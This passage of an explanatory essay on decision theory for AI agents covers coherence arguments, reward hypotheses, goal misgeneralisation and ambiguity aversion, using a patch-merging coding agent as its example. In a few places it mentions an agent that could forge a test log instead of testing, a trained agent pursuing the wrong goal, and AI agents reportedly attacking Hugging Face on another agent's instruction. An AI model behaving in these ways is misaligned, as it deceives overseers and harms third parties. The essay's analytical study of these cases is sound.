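If the family contains every distribution, the distribution at the minimum is the exact Bayesian belief. By minimizing, the agent avoids calculating the total probability of the observation, the sum that makes Bayes's rule hard to compute.

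Planners can also reduce the computation needed to choose a policy. Some compute values only at a selection of beliefs that the agent is likely to reach, and others restrict the policy to a fixed amount of memory. Still others add a bonus for each observation based on how much information it is expected to provide. The bonus replaces some of the planning needed to work out a test's value, but it can also make an agent run pointless tests. For example, at a prior of 0.96, the coding agent's test still provides about 0.07 bits of information on average, although neither result would change what the agent does.

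## Choosing what the utility function ranges over

So far the coding agent has cared about three outcomes: "fix works", "nothing ships" and "service breaks". The modeller chose that list, and a longer one can make almost any behaviour look consistent. Suppose the agent merges a patch with a 60 per cent chance of being sound but holds one with an 80 per cent chance. With the three outcomes in their usual order, no utility function fits both choices, because merging the first patch requires "nothing ships" to have a utility of at most 0.6 and holding the second requires at least 0.8. But the modeller could treat "fix works, after a report of 60 per cent" and "fix works, after a report of 80 per cent" as different outcomes. If the second of these outcomes has a low enough utility, both choices maximise expected utility.

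### Any policy maximises some utility function

The longest possible list treats every complete history as a separate outcome. Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and let $\pi$ be any policy that picks one action after each history. Define

$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ picks,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ produces only histories worth 1, whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1. Since $U$ never exceeds 1, $\pi$ maximises expected utility. This holds whatever the agent believes.

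If $\pi$ sometimes randomises, we can assign utility 1 to every history whose actions all have some chance of occurring under $\pi$. Then $\pi$ still maximises expected utility, but so does any policy that only takes actions $\pi$ might take.

A coding agent that crashed on start-up and never does anything maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories without any actions and 0 to the rest. Bales gives the example of an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It ends up with an apple again and three pence less, so it seems to have cyclic preferences. But it maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that series of trades. Bales also avoids the cycle by dating the outcomes. If the agent prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2 and an apple to a carrot at time 3, its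 preferences contain no cycle.

If histories include the offers, no outcome ever appears in two different offers. Restarting such an agent and offering it different lotteries therefore can't expose an inconsistency in its preferences.

### What this does to predictions

Some people argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility and will therefore be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed systems as ones that consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reasoning that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The crashed coding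 agent, for example, maximises some utility function but isn't goal-directed.

Bales makes a similar point about an argument that starts from the claim that capable systems will avoid exploitation. He adds a premise he calls *informativeness*, that knowing a system will act as if it maximises expected utility helps us make useful predictions about what it will do. The argument doesn't need this premise to reach its conclusion, but without it the conclusion would be of little use. Bales thinks the premise is plainly false as it stands, because every possible course of action can be described as maximising expected utility.

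The problem may be only that whole histories are too fine-grained. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers replacing them with snapshots of the world at a single moment. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions but still endorses the main argument. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only snapshots matter, and the traveller could have stayed put, the trip looks like a mistake, but if histories matter, the traveller may prefer the round trip to staying put.

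Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots, and that many sensible goals are not about them. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. There may not be any single moment that contains enough information to settle whether that happened, because records can be lost or forged. Another person may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

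The coding agent's developers might likewise want it to test each patch before merging. The modeller can add a test log to the snapshot, but an agent whose utility depends only on the log would be indifferent between running the test and forging the log.

If utility ranges over snapshots, we also have to decide whether they include the agent's memories. If they do, the traveller never returns to the same state, since it now remembers the trip, and its circular route is no longer evidence of incoherence. If they don't, some sensible behaviour looks incoherent. For example, an agent that pays for a test ends up with the same code and less money, having gained only knowledge. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

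### Restrictions that restore predictions

That seems too pessimistic if the modeller has good reason to rule out most utility functions. Suppose a trader cares only about what it has at the end, and prefers more money to less. It won't complete the circle of fruit, because by not trading it could keep the apple and the three pence. Both assumptions are necessary. A trader that cared only about the final state but preferred less money to more would complete the circle.

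The earlier example of ten tests shows how much restricting the utility function can narrow the set of possible decision rules. There are $2^{1024}$ rules for turning the ten results into a decision, and each maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories. If the agent cares only about the three outcomes, in their usual order, and knows that the tests have equal error rates and independent errors, then, apart from ties, it must merge when at least $k$ tests pass, for some $k$ from 0 to 11 (where 11 means never). This leaves only twelve rules, so an observer who sees the agent merge after six passes can predict that it will merge after eight.

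Another option is to require the utility function to be simple. The function in the proof contains a complete copy of the policy, so for an arbitrary rule over ten tests it has to list 1,024 decisions. A modeller who already has that list gains nothing by calling it a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that an object we can *usefully* model as a maximiser will seem goal-directed. One way to make "usefully" more precise is to ask whether the utility function is much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Simplicity isn't enough by itself, because a function that assigns 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else is very simple, but an agent that maximises it wouldn't seem goal-directed.

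The modeller can also require one utility function to fit the agent's behaviour in several settings. A thermostat connected to a heater acts as if it wants the room to be at a certain temperature. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead, so that it turns on the cooling when the room gets too cold and makes the room colder still. A utility function over room temperatures fits the first setting but not the second. A utility function that rewards switching on below the set temperature fits both, though it only restates the thermostat's policy. The requirement therefore favours whichever utility function fits all the settings, even if it isn't defined over final states.

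The agent's beliefs need restricting too, and Bales suggests assuming that very capable systems will have fairly well-calibrated probabilities. To restrict their utilities, he suggests either studying current training techniques, if future systems are likely to be developed from them, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Grace argues that incentives for agents and their makers can discourage behaviour that coherence alone would permit.

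These are substantive claims about AI systems, and the original argument was attractive partly because it seemed not to need such claims. If we learn that a system values each game of chess it wins, at any time and in any place, we can guess that it will try to survive and acquire resources, but that guess rests mostly on what we know about its goal. Bales accepts this but wants to keep expected-utility models as one kind of model among several.

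### When a reward can replace a utility function over histories

Reinforcement learning uses a different restriction, under which the whole history can matter, but only through a sum of rewards for individual steps. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what conditions preferences must satisfy for this to be true.

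The outcomes are finite histories, which are sequences of *transitions*. Each transition consists of an observation and an action. If preferences among lotteries over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is a utility function $u$ on histories. We can always turn $u$ into a reward by defining the reward at each step as the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, where $h\cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the transition $t$. But that reward may depend on everything in $h$. A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest transition, and deriving one requires a further axiom.

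Let $t\cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with the transition $t$ added to the front of every history in it. *Temporal $\gamma$-indifference* requires that each transition $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in utility between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$. When $\gamma(t)=1$, an agent facing two equally likely histories doesn't care which of them starts with an extra step $t$.

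The *Markov reward theorem* is that preferences satisfy these five axioms exactly when some reward function $r$, together with $\gamma$, gives

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $u$ represents the preferences by its expected value and the empty history has a utility of 0.

To derive the formula from the axiom, we choose $u$ so that $u(\varepsilon)=0$, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty history, and let $r(t)=u(t)$. We apply the new axiom with $A=h$ and $B=\varepsilon$, take expected utilities of both sides and multiply by $1+\gamma(t)$. This gives $u(t\cdot h)+\gamma(t)u(\varepsilon)=u(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, which is the formula because $u(\varepsilon)=0$. Conversely, the formula implies that $u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)=r(t)$ for every lottery $A$. Equating the left-hand side for $A$ and $B$ and rearranging gives the axiom.

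The preferences also determine the type of objective. If $\gamma$ is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting. If $\gamma(t)=0$, nothing after $t$ matters, as at the end of a game.

### Related conditions

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a more intuitive axiom, *memorylessness*. If two lotteries begin in the same state, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on how it reached that state. Adding a transition $t$ to the front of both therefore leaves their ranking unchanged, so the utilities of continuations with $t$ in front represent the same preferences as the utilities of those continuations alone. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, the utility with $t$ in front must then equal the utility without it, multiplied by a positive factor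 $m(t)$, plus a constant $r(t)$, which is the reward. The factor $m(t)$ can be larger than 1, but it can't be 0, because the agent would then be indifferent about everything that came after $t$.

They also describe two stronger conditions, which bring us back towards utilities over final states:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Form of the utility function |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h)$, with $m(t)>0$ |
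| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with $0\leq\gamma(t)\leq 1$ |
| Additivity | $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+u(h)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | $u(h)=\Phi(\text{last state})-\Phi(\text{first state})$ |

Under path-obliviousness, only the first and last states matter, so any route that returns to its starting state has a utility of 0. Ngo's traveller ends up $150 poorer, so it doesn't quite return to its starting state. If $\Phi$ increases with money, the trip has negative utility.

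Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that histories are the right things to compare. Suppose a coding agent merges an untested patch that happens to be sound. The history looks fine, but the agent took a serious risk, and it's unclear whether a preference between histories should reflect what happened or what could have happened. Pitis instead defines preferences over *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from it, so the comparison takes place before the uncertainty is resolved.

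Pitis adds three axioms to the standard four: dynamic consistency, a mild form of impatience, and indifference between policies that lead to the same random process. The resulting discount factor can vary with the state and action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run. Pitis shows why a fixed discount isn't enough with the example of an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and four routes that include jumps have their own utilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four mixed routes give −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the low one, which reverses their order. The same reversal happens with every fixed discount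 factor below 1.

This matters less for an agent that always acts optimally. Pitis proves that some reward with a fixed discount factor gives the best policy its correct utility in every state. The errors appear when someone uses that reward to compare worse policies, as a developer does when deciding which of two imperfect agents to deploy.

### Picking up exactly one key

Suppose an agent's task is to pick up exactly one key. Let $t$ be the transition in which it sees a key and picks it up. One pickup should have a utility of 1, and no pickups or several should have a utility of 0. By the formula,

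$$u(t)=r(t)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad u(t\cdot t)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(t)=1+\gamma(t).$$

For two pickups to be worth 0, $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −1, but the theorem allows only values from 0 to 1. Even −1 wouldn't solve the problem, because three pickups would then be worth $1+(-1)\times 0=1$, and the agent would prefer an odd number of keys to an even number.

We can also see the failure directly in the axiom. Let $A$ be one pickup and $B$ the empty history. The left-hand side is a lottery between two keys and no keys, both of which are worthless. The right-hand side is one key for certain. The agent can't be indifferent between the two sides, whatever $\gamma(t)$ is.

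The problem is that the agent's observations don't distinguish a second pickup from the first. Suppose they also record how many keys it has already picked up. The first, second and later pickups are then different transitions, and we can give them rewards of 1, −1 and 0, with $\gamma=1$, so that one key is worth 1 and two or more are worth 0. The axiom also covers impossible histories, such as one that starts with a second pickup, so the agent's preferences about those must fit the same sums. Alternatively, the designer could end the task after the first pickup by setting $\gamma(t)=0$, which prevents a second pickup without penalizing it.

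Pitis generalizes the first repair by grouping histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next, then treating each group as a state. Preferences then depend only on the state. However, there may be infinitely many groups. In the worst case, every history is in its own group, so we can't infer the agent's preferences after one history from what we learn about it after another, and the triviality result applies again.

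### Tasks that rewards can't express

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues studied which preferences among policies a reward can capture if it depends only on the current state and action. They gave two kinds of counterexample, preferences that no such reward can capture. In one kind, an agent must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Picking up a key in exactly one of two rooms is a task of this kind. Bowling and colleagues show that such preferences violate temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Abel and colleagues later showed that adding information to the state solves the problem.

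In their other kind of task, the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so no utility function over histories can separate them. Bowling and colleagues treat a preference between such policies as a violation of one of their background assumptions, and Pitis's axioms also require indifference. That is reasonable if the state is unreachable. But a developer may care whether a coding agent would delete a database on request, even if nobody has made the request yet. If there is some chance that somebody will, policies that respond differently to the request produce different distributions over histories, and the developer's preference can fit the theory.

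A goal with a hard limit can violate the original four axioms. Suppose an operator wants as many working fixes as possible, with at most a 10 per cent chance of breaking the service. A patch has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of breaking the service. Merging it would exceed the limit, so the operator prefers holding. But tossing a fair coin to decide whether to merge or hold gives a 40 per cent chance of a working fix and a 10 per cent chance of a broken service, which is within the limit, so the operator prefers the coin toss to holding. This violates independence, which requires anyone who prefers holding to merging to also prefer holding to an even mixture of the two. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained decision processes, a standard way to build safety limits into reinforcement learning. A richer observation can't fix this, because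 the violation doesn't involve memory.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is a *reward machine*, which has a finite number of internal states that change as the agent acts and determine its current reward. A reward machine that counts pickups up to two can specify the key task. Another is *linear temporal logic*, which builds formulas from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" and scores a policy by its probability of making the formula true. An example is "Eventually pick up a key, and never pick up another afterwards".

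Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two can't, so none of them can replace the others. Some of the 17 methods they compare can express every task that the methods below them in the comparison can, but they suspect that nobody can optimise these more expressive methods efficiently in general. They also note that many existing methods for learning a reward from human judgements assume a Markov reward, and so can't learn a goal like the key task unless someone first adds the count to the state.

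### Training reward and the trained system's utility

A reward that perfectly expresses a designer's preferences may still poorly describe the system trained on it. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to make high-scoring actions more likely. This produces a policy, which selects actions based on histories and need not represent the reward. The utility function that best describes the policy depends on what the policy does, including in situations where nobody ever calculated a reward.

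Suppose developers train the coding agent on old patches, with a reward of 1 for a working fix, 0.7 for shipping nothing and 0 for breaking the service. Every sound patch in this archive passes its test and every faulty one fails. An agent that cares about the three outcomes and an agent that just likes merging patches that pass will both merge exactly the patches that pass. Both get the highest possible reward, so training on these patches can't favour one over the other.

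After deployment, the agent uses the less reliable test from earlier, which passes 90 per cent of sound patches and 20 per cent of faulty ones. It receives a patch from a source whose patches are sound only 30 per cent of the time. A pass raises the probability that the patch is sound to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. An agent that cares about the outcomes and knows these figures will hold the patch, since 0.66 is less than 0.7. The agent that likes patches to pass the test will merge it and get a lower expected reward. An observer who sees the agent merge still can't tell which kind it is, because an agent that cares about outcomes but believes the test is as reliable as it was in training would also merge. Giving the agent the correct error rates, and checking that it believes them, would help the observer tell the two apart.

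Levine supports his warning about training scores by citing Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and experiments by Langosco and colleagues on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. These experiments show that the training reward can be the wrong utility function, but not how to work out the right one. Levine says that a theory that could predict an agent's utility function from its training would be an important advance.

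Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own objective, so it is often unclear which reward a modeller would use as the finished model's utility function. According to Levine, a model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. More recently, developers have added training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

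A model's goals can also come from its input. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set about hacking the website Hugging Face, and Levine reports that another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. A utility function that ranks only the final state of the website might describe those agents during the attack, but it would not help predict what the same models do when someone asks them to fix a bug. A function that fits both cases has to range over histories that include the instructions. The modeller then needs to specify which instructions the agent follows and from whom, because otherwise the function will fit any behaviour.

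## Deciding without a single probability distribution

So far the coding agent has had a single probability that the patch is sound, 0.6, inferred from its bets. Suppose instead that the patch comes from a new contributor. The agent has records of several similar contributors, whose rates of sound patches ranged from 50 to 80 per cent, but no evidence about which of them the new one resembles. It could pick a probability in that range, but the evidence doesn't favour any particular one.

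### Ellsberg's urn

Many people facing evidence like this don't choose as if they had picked a number. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
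| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $P(\text{red})>P(\text{black})$. The second requires

$$P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow}),$$

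so $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$. No probability distribution satisfies both conditions.

Changing the curve of the utility function doesn't help, because there are only two prizes. Buchak's risk function accommodated Allais's choices, but it doesn't help here either, because with two prizes an agent that follows her theory still takes whichever bet it thinks is more likely to win.

The choices violate the sure-thing principle because the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so that payment should not affect which one people prefer. But it does affect which bet has known odds. "Red" wins with probability 1/3 and "black or yellow" with probability 2/3, while the odds of the other two bets depend on the unknown proportion of black to yellow. Ellsberg called what people seem to avoid here "ambiguity", which depends on how much information they have about the odds, how reliable it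 is and whether it is consistent.

Ellsberg collected these responses informally, not in a controlled experiment. Some people, including Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or said that they would. Others, including Savage, knew the axioms well but made choices that violated them, and decided to keep those choices after thinking them over.

### Whether the choices are mistakes

A Bayesian can reply that someone with no information to distinguish black from yellow should give each a probability of 1/3, and should then be indifferent between the bets in each pair. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people who choose otherwise are misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet can often influence the odds or knows more about them, as the seller of a used car knows more about its condition. Avoiding unknown odds is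 then prudent, but it serves no purpose when nobody can tamper with the urn. If so, the aversion to unknown odds should depend on whether an opponent could have set them, which we wouldn't expect if it were a matter of taste.

The argument against a precise prior is that the agent doesn't know enough to justify one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes a policymaker who accepts Savage's axioms. The axioms require her to have a probability that the world will warm by at least two degrees in the next five years, but they don't determine what it should be. The coding agent is in the same position. If it settles on 0.65, the middle of its range, it will treat the new contributor's patch just like one from a contributor whose last thousand patches were sound 65 per cent of the time.

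A Bayesian agent can represent the difference by spreading its belief over the possible rates, so that it revises its estimate faster for the new contributor. But only the average rate matters for a single decision to merge or hold. To calculate that average, the agent has to weight the rates, and it has no evidence about the weights either.

Bewley (2002) also objects, in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, that people bet against each other less than the Bayesian model implies. If two people share the same aims and information but choose differently, the model generally implies that they have different probabilities and would be willing to bet against each other. Yet people often disagree about joint decisions and rarely bet on them. If each person has a range of probabilities, they will bet on an event only when one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

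### Judging each option by its worst case

Let $C$ be the set of priors that the agent takes seriously. *Maxmin expected utility* values an act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If $C$ allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, "red" is worth 1/3 and "black" is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow ones, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. The agent therefore makes the common choices, preferring "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

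Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derive this rule in Anscombe and Aumann's framework by weakening independence. Their weaker axiom, *certainty-independence*, requires that mixing two acts with a third preserve their ranking only when the third gives the same lottery in every state. Other mixtures may change the ranking because they can act as hedges. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning, regardless of what the urn contains.

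"Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior" (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) requires independence only for mixtures with constant acts, whose outcome is the same in every state. It adds an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors, for some utility function. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all acts.

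Since the set comes from the agent's choices, it need not contain every distribution the evidence allows. Someone who knows only Ellsberg's description of the urn might choose as if it held between 20 and 40 black balls. They would still make the common choices, but would pay more for a bet on black than someone who allowed for the urn having no black balls.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, keeps a single measure of likelihood, $v$, but doesn't require it to be additive. In the urn, $v(\text{black})$ and $v(\text{yellow})$ can both be 0 while $v(\text{black or yellow})$ is 2/3. *Choquet expected utility* is Buchak's formula with $v$ in place of her transformed probabilities, so each possible improvement on the worst outcome is weighted by the $v$ of doing at least that well. (Choquet values also appear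 in models of universal agents, such as the one that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.)

Schmeidler also weakens independence. Two acts are *comonotonic* if there are no two states where one act has a better outcome in the first state than in the second, while the other act has a worse one. Independence must hold only when all the acts involved are comonotonic, because such acts can't hedge one another. Bets on black and on yellow aren't comonotonic, so the axiom allows the agent to value a mixture of them more highly than either bet.

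The Choquet and maxmin rules agree when $v$ is *convex*, meaning that $v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\geq v(A)+v(B)$ for all events $A$ and $B$. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the Choquet value is then the lowest expected utility over all distributions that give each event $A$ a probability of at least $v(A)$. The rules can differ when $v$ isn't convex. For example, the Choquet rule with a suitable $v$ can represent the preferences of the minority of people who prefer "black" to "red" and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". These preferences show a liking for ambiguity, which maxmin can't represent.

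### Leaving some options unranked

Bewley keeps independence but drops completeness. The agent prefers one act to another only if every prior in the set agrees:

$$f\succ g\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))>\sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))\ \text{ for every } P\in C.$$

This rule doesn't rank "red" against "black", or "red or yellow" against "black or yellow". It permits the common choices but doesn't predict them. Bewley keeps preferences complete over lotteries with known probabilities, so gaps in the ranking come only from beliefs in his theory. An agent that can't compare two values, however, may have gaps even when it knows every probability.

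According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think rationality doesn't require complete preferences, but most decision theorists want incomplete preferences to be completable without violating the other axioms. Bewley's preferences meet this condition, because they can be completed by using any single prior from the set.

To say more about what the agent does, Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

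### The patch decision with a range of priors

Suppose the coding agent's prior for "sound" can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and it can run the original test. The expected utility of each policy changes linearly with the prior, so its lowest value is at one end of the range:

| Policy | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hold | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Test, merge only on a pass | 0.765 | 0.888 | 0.765 |

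A maxmin agent runs the test, and so does a Choquet agent with $v(\text{sound})=0.5$ and $v(\text{faulty})=0.2$. The testing policy is worth 0.97 to the Choquet agent if the patch is sound and 0.56 if it is faulty, so its value is $0.56+0.5\times 0.41$, or 0.765 again.

Bewley's rule also ranks testing above merging and holding, because testing does better than both at every prior in the range. It leaves merging and holding unranked, since holding is better when the prior is below 0.7 and merging is better when it is above. If the test is unavailable, inertia makes the agent follow the default. The agent holds if nothing ships without its approval, but it merges if the release system merges every patch that nobody blocks. A developer who uses this rule therefore has to choose the default carefully. The maxmin agent holds in both systems.

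Inertia also protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Suppose the agent is about to merge, and a trader offers to let it hold instead, then offers to let it merge in exchange for 0.01 in utility. Neither trade is worse at every prior, so an agent that chose arbitrarily between unranked options might accept both and end up merging with 0.01 less utility. An agent with inertia rejects the first trade because it doesn't prefer holding.

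Gilboa and colleagues apply Bewley's rule and maxmin to the same set of priors. They interpret Bewley's ranking as the choices an agent can convince others are right, and the maxmin ranking as the choices others can't convince it are wrong. The coding agent could defend running the test to anyone who accepted its utilities and its range of probabilities. It couldn't defend holding over merging in the same way, but without a test it would still have to choose between them.

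These choices don't show that the agent has a range of priors. An agent with a single prior of 0.5 would make the same choices as the maxmin agent, because no policy does better when the patch is faulty than when it is sound. Bewley notes more generally that maxmin agents may behave much like expected-utility maximisers when their utility already differs between states. An observer can tell the two agents apart by adding a bet that wins if the patch is faulty. The maxmin agent values a prize of 1 on "sound" at 0.5 and the same prize on "faulty" at 0.2. With a single prior, the two values would add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.7, and the difference of 0.3 is the width of the agent's range of priors.

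### When new information reverses a choice

Suppose the maxmin agent is choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and will be told whether the ball is yellow before it has to commit. Both bets win if the ball is yellow. The agent plans to bet on black if it hears "not yellow", because that plan is worth 2/3 and a plan to bet on red is worth 1/3.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions each of its priors on this. If the urn holds $n$ black balls, the probability of red is now $30/(30+n)$, which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3 in its worst case and a bet on black is worth 0 in its worst case, so the agent bets on red and abandons its plan.

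*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an urn of this kind to show that the conflict isn't limited to one rule. The agent plans to bet on red if yellow pays nothing, and on black if yellow pays the prize. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the choice between red and black is the same in both problems. An agent that ignores outcomes that can no longer happen must pick the same colour in both, so it can't carry out both plans.

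Al-Najjar and Weinstein show how such an agent can lose money. Suppose it holds a ticket for "red or yellow" and pays a small fee for the right to switch to "black or yellow" after the announcement. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent now prefers red and doesn't switch. Whichever ball is drawn, it keeps its original ticket and loses the fee. An agent that foresaw this wouldn't buy the right to switch, but it would give up almost a third of the prize's utility to choose its bet without hearing the announcement.

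The test in the patch decision doesn't cause this problem. The agent's probabilities for "sound" run from about 0.82 to 0.95 after a pass, all above the 0.7 it needs to merge, and from about 0.11 to 0.33 after a fail. The plan to merge only on a pass therefore remains best under every prior. Bewley's rule avoids such reversals in general, provided the agent updates every prior, because any preference that holds under all the priors still holds after the update. In the urn example, the rule leaves the two bets unranked both before and after the announcement, so no preference is reversed.

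### Ways to avoid the reversal

A developer can make the agent commit to its plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its later choices will then depend on sunk costs. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the agent can pay in advance to make yellow a winning colour too. It will pay any price below 10/3. At a price of 3, it pays and commits to betting on black if the ball isn't yellow. At a price of 4, it doesn't pay and commits to betting on red. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it has the same evidence and the same available bets in both cases, yet it bets on different colours.

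Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these seemingly unreasonable results come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In this example, black was attractive because black and yellow together had known odds, and the announcement removes that advantage. To benefit from the hedge, an agent has to accept that part of its plan will look odd later.

The developer can instead restrict the set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call a set *rectangular* if combining one prior's probabilities for the next observation with other priors' probabilities after that observation always gives a prior in the set. They prove that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes's rule. The agent can then plan backwards as in a POMDP, using the worst probabilities for the next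 observation at each step.

The urn's natural set isn't rectangular for this announcement. "Not yellow" has a probability of 1/3 if there are no black balls, and red has a probability of 1/3 after "not yellow" if there are no yellow balls. Combining the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Other combinations raise it as high as 1. When the set includes all these combinations, "black or yellow" is worth 0 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. The agent now plans to bet on red and does so, but it no longer chooses "black or yellow", the second of Ellsberg's choices. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn, since the original set is already rectangular if the announcement is "red" or "not red".

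Hanany and Klibanoff change the update rule instead. Their agent applies Bayes's rule to only some of its priors, chosen so that its original plan remains best. If yellow pays the prize, the agent can discard every prior with fewer than 15 black balls. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst-case probability of black is then 1/3, the same as that of red, and discarding slightly more priors makes black strictly better. If yellow pays nothing, the agent can keep all its priors.

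Sometimes the agent has to use entirely different priors in the two problems. Suppose the agent is also offered a safe option that pays the same as the other bets if the ball is yellow and is worth 0.6 of the prize if it is red or black. The agent still plans to bet on red when yellow pays nothing and on black when yellow pays the prize. To prefer red to the safe option after learning that the ball is not yellow, it must keep only priors with at most 20 black balls. To prefer black to the safe option, it must keep only priors with at least 45. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that evidence alone should determine such beliefs, and that the rule gives the agent no guidance beyond sticking to its plan. It is therefore simpler for a designer to commit the agent to the plan directly, but a rectangular set is more useful when the agent has many steps to plan.

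### When to use a worst-case rule

Worst-case reasoning is most useful when an opponent can choose the odds. Suppose a hostile contributor can make anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent of its patches sound, knows the agent's policy and wants the service to break. It will choose 50 per cent, so 0.765 is the right value for testing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would model this as a game rather than as ambiguity aversion, which makes the contributor's aims explicit. If the contributor would gain nothing from a broken service, the worst case no longer predicts what it will do.

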